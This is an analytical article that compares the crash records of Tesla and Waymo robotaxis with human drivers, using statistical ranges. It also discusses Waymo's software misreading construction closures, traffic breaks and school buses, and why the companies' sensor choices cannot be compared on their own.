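Tesla's taxis had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 paid miles between the opening of the Austin service in June 2025 and mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true average could be from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Tesla began removing its safety monitors only on 22 January, so for practically all of that distance an employee was in the front of the car, ready to intervene.

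People who agree on these figures still disagree about how much worse they are than human driving. *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) gives two human baselines, and *More On Robotaxis* quotes a third that adjusts for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage go unreported, so a reported rate of one such crash per 500,000 miles would mean an actual rate of one per 200,000.

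| Human baseline | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's rate as a multiple (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions: one per 229,000 miles | 3.5 | 4.0 (2.2 to 6.7) |
| Police-reported crashes: one per 500,000 miles | 1.6 | 8.8 (4.8 to 14.7) |
| Including unreported crashes: one per 200,000 miles | 4.0 | 3.5 (1.9 to 5.9) |

All three baselines make Tesla look worse than human drivers, but many of its crashes were minor. Of the five in December and January, one involved a bus while the Tesla was stationary, two were bumps at 1 and 2 mph while reversing, one was a collision with a truck at 4 mph, and in one the car drove straight into a fixed object at 17 mph. If half of the 14 crashes were too slight to count in a human baseline, the rate would be one crash per 114,000 miles, with a range from 55,000 to 284,000, which includes two of the three baselines. But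 the monitors may have prevented other crashes. Tesla also kept its crash descriptions confidential at the time, which made it hard for outsiders to tell serious crashes from trivial ones.

In July 2026 Elluswamy told investors that the taxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Even if "notable" meant any injury, the rule of three would only put the rate of injury crashes below one per 127,000 miles. An average human driver would have a 29 per cent chance of covering that distance in Austin without an injury crash, by Waymo's estimate for the city. Tesla also chose which incidents to count as notable. NHTSA data compiled by Motorhead show three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so at least six had happened by the time Elluswamy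 spoke.

By the end of September, the driverless taxis had crashed 24 times in nearly 2 million miles, or about once every 83,000 miles (95 per cent range: 56,000 to 130,000). For driverless cars, crashes seem to have grown more slowly than miles, although Motorhead, a critic of the company, argues that crashes grew faster. Between six and nine of the crashes happened in the first 380,000 miles, or one every 42,000 to 63,000 miles. The remaining 15 to 18 happened in about 1.6 million miles, or one every 90,000 to 107,000.

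Tesla compares more favourably on injuries. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash in which somebody needed hospital treatment. If that was the only injury, the rate would be 0.5 per million miles, or at most 2.8 allowing for chance. Waymo estimates the human rate in Austin at 3.25 and its own rate there at 0.52. Tesla's driverless taxis may therefore already injure fewer people per mile than average drivers, but 2 million miles are too few to tell whether they match Waymo. Later corrections could also change the result. Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash as property damage only, then added months later that somebody had gone to hospital.

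Tesla's newest taxi is the Cybercab, a two-seater without pedals or a steering wheel. It crashed eight times in the two months after its launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four crashes happened at about 5 mph or less while it was operating as a driverless taxi, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with injuries happened at higher speeds, in trials with a test driver aboard.

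On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced that its taxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not say whether this includes supervised miles. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo still drives seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationally, although Tesla's taxis briefly overtook it in Austin in October. Tesla's figure probably does include supervised miles, because a seventh of Waymo's spring mileage would have added only about 5 million miles to Tesla's driverless total in October and November.

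Tesla's fleet has grown to more than 1,300 cars, according to a crowd-sourced count. Most operate in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser than in most states. The Cybercab runs in Austin and Dallas and is due to start in Miami on 10 December. Tesla does not have permission to sell driverless rides in California.

### Cars that had the information and misread it

Waymo has a low crash rate, but its software may still fail to interpret some of what its sensors detect. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three had just entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and another appeared to try to get past a police traffic break. The department called the repeated incursions into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety.

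Cones, barriers and work trucks are solid objects, so the cars probably detected them but failed to identify the road as closed. A detailed map could have made this worse, because it would have shown the lanes as open, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

The traffic break, in which a police car weaves across all the lanes with its lights flashing to slow the traffic behind it, is an even clearer problem of interpretation. A self-driving car that hasn't learned this custom detects a slow vehicle with an empty road beyond it, so overtaking seems sensible. More accurate distance measurements would not help. The car has to learn the custom, as with the left-turn waiting areas that confused Teslas in China.

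Waymo had already tried to fix the construction problem. After similar incidents on 18 May it halted freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 taxis to stop them driving into highway construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that after the November incidents Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market, although California's order applied only in that state. According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, it had been using freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it doesn't cover any of these incidents.

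Two older recalls had similar causes. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software predicted the pickup's path wrongly. In May 2024 another Waymo hit a telephone pole in an alley. The company found that its software had underestimated the harm that hitting the pole would do. Waymo fixed both faults without new sensors by changing its software and, for the pole, its map.

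The pickup also illustrates a risk specific to fleets. When one human driver misjudges an unusual sight, the next may judge it correctly, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat the mistake. The three cars that entered the same closure may be another example.

*Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports that federal regulators are investigating many cases in which Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Austin's school district had counted about 20 cases by December 2025, including some after a software update meant to prevent them. Waymo issued a recall that month. A stopped school bus is large and yellow, with flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm, so the sensors should detect it easily. Waymo said that in one case in Atlanta, its car had approached from an angle where the lights and sign were not visible. Even then, a cautious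 driver would have inferred from the stopped bus that children might be crossing.

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 exposed a weakness outside the car, in Waymo's remote support. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and many Waymo taxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they passed more than 7,000 such signals that day. But some cars first sent requests for a remote worker to confirm the decision, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed.

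Remote workers can quickly fall behind when many cars need help at once. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds per question, for a total of 2,400 answers an hour. If 500 cars each send one question an hour, the waits are short. If each car reaches ten dark junctions an hour and sends a question at six of them, 3,000 questions arrive each hour and the queue grows by 600. The cars had the information to cross, but the software was not confident enough to act on it, and the remote team was too small to handle the requests.

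In one collision, the car did lack information. A Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle and that its car braked sooner than a human driver probably would have. No sensor on the car could have detected the child any earlier, so the software could only have allowed for a hidden child by driving slowly outside the school.

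### Large learned models in Waymo's cars

Waymo does not rely on rigid hand-written rules, though its mistakes at closures and school buses might suggest that it does. Its software is much closer to Tesla's than the usual contrast between modular and end-to-end stacks implies. Waymo once used many specialised networks, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable as the service grows. Waymo now uses a few large models and distils them into smaller ones that fit the car's computer, much as Tesla did for HW3.

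*ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of slides, describes Waymo's main model as having three parts. An encoder combines the data from cameras, lidar and radar. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets the scene and can express its reasoning in text. A decoder uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and to choose the car's actions.

Along with a list of objects, the encoder passes on embeddings, which are long strings of numbers that a network has learned to use to describe the scene. The planner is therefore not limited to the listed objects. Waymo trains the parts together, as in an end-to-end stack.

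Waymo's vision-language model, like the one in Li Auto's 2024 system, only provides hints to a faster part that does the driving. Waymo gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. In principle the same model could recognise a construction closure or a traffic break, but the November incidents suggest that it doesn't yet do so reliably, or that the rest of the system doesn't always use its hints.

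A clearer difference between Waymo's system and a single network is its separate validation layer. This second AI-based system on the car checks every path the main model proposes and blocks any that would exceed physical limits or break traffic laws. Waymo argues that a network that turns pixels directly into steering would be too hard to understand, and that a driverless car needs an independent check. The argument is reasonable, though Waymo has a commercial interest in it. The check is also less independent if it relies on the same information as the main model. If both systems identify a closed lane as open, the validation layer won't block a path for using that lane.

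Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as going further than Waymo towards systems that learn the whole driving task. The difference is one of degree, since Tesla's network also produces outputs engineers can inspect, and Waymo's large models also learn from data what matters for driving.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains and tests its driving model with two other AI systems, a simulator and a critic. The simulated traffic reacts to the car, unlike the recorded traffic in AlpaSim. The critic looks for bad driving in millions of real miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones, so engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. Tesla has its own simulator and ways of selecting clips, so the two companies also handle rare events in similar ways.

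### Why the comparison does not isolate the sensors

Waymo's taxis have lidar and radar and Tesla's don't, but the companies also differ in almost everything else that affects safety. Waymo, for example, maps each area in detail before it starts a service there. These maps are especially useful in poor visibility. In fog, a car can use the mapped position of the kerb to stay in its lane even if no sensor detects the kerb. Some of the benefit attributed to lidar may therefore come from the map.

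Understanding AI estimated that such maps would cost about $2 million for the San Francisco area's 43,000 lane-miles of road, at a generous $50 per lane-mile. Waymo's rivals often describe them as too expensive to extend across a country. Once an area is mapped, the taxis can update the map as they drive. Tesla also uses maps, though less detailed ones. Dolgov said in 2024 that Waymo's cars drove through altered construction zones hundreds or even thousands of times a day, so they can cope when the map is wrong, though they sometimes fail.

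The companies also use remote workers differently. Waymo's remote workers answer queries the car sends and offer advice, but the car still drives itself. Dolgov said that a Waymo keeps going if it loses its connection. Tesla's remote workers can take the controls. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote worker was driving a Tesla taxi, three of them after Tesla began removing the monitors. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, also describes a crash report that Tesla formally classified as a remote-operator collision. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox since 2021 contain no such case.

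These crashes are hard to use as evidence about sensors or software. A person steered into the obstacle, but was driving only because the software could not continue. Without the three driverless cases, Tesla's record to September would be 21 crashes, or one every 95,000 miles. A system will also appear more capable than it is if a remote driver takes over in the hardest situations, just as supervised FSD does.

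Waymo's cars have backup steering and braking in case the main systems fail, whereas a car built for owners can rely on the driver to press the brake pedal. These backups protect against failures unrelated to what the car can see. Waymo has also had far longer to find its mistakes. It began in 2009 and took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads, while Tesla began removing safety monitors seven months after opening its service. Waymo considers upgrading a driver-assistance system to full autonomy a "false summit", because human supervisors deal with situations that a driverless car would have to handle alone. Tesla's driverless miles show that the upgrade is possible, but not yet that it is as safe as Waymo's approach.

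The two companies also drive in different places. Both operate in Austin, but Waymo has driven most of its miles in California and Phoenix. A fair test would run both taxis on the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather. It could show which taxi is safer, but not how much Waymo's lidar contributed, because it would compare two whole systems.

Waymo's own recordings come closer to isolating the effect of the sensors than any comparison between companies can, because they show the same people at the same moment through different sensors. In the talk where he discussed camera-only systems, Dolgov showed a pedestrian in a Phoenix dust storm, people climbing over a barrier onto a road at night, and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. In each case the camera image was nearly useless, while the lidar showed the people clearly. He argued that with weak sensing the safety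 curve "flattens out way too early". However, Waymo chose these examples, and software can sometimes extract more from a dark image than a viewer can see.

How much such cases matter depends on whether a driverless taxi has to be safer than the average driver or as safe as Waymo's. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes in 271 million miles, compared with the 93 expected of average drivers. If removing lidar and radar had added one such crash every 10 million miles, the total would have been 34, almost five times as many but still 63 per cent below the human figure. Without those sensors, a taxi could therefore be safer than the average driver but less safe than Waymo's.
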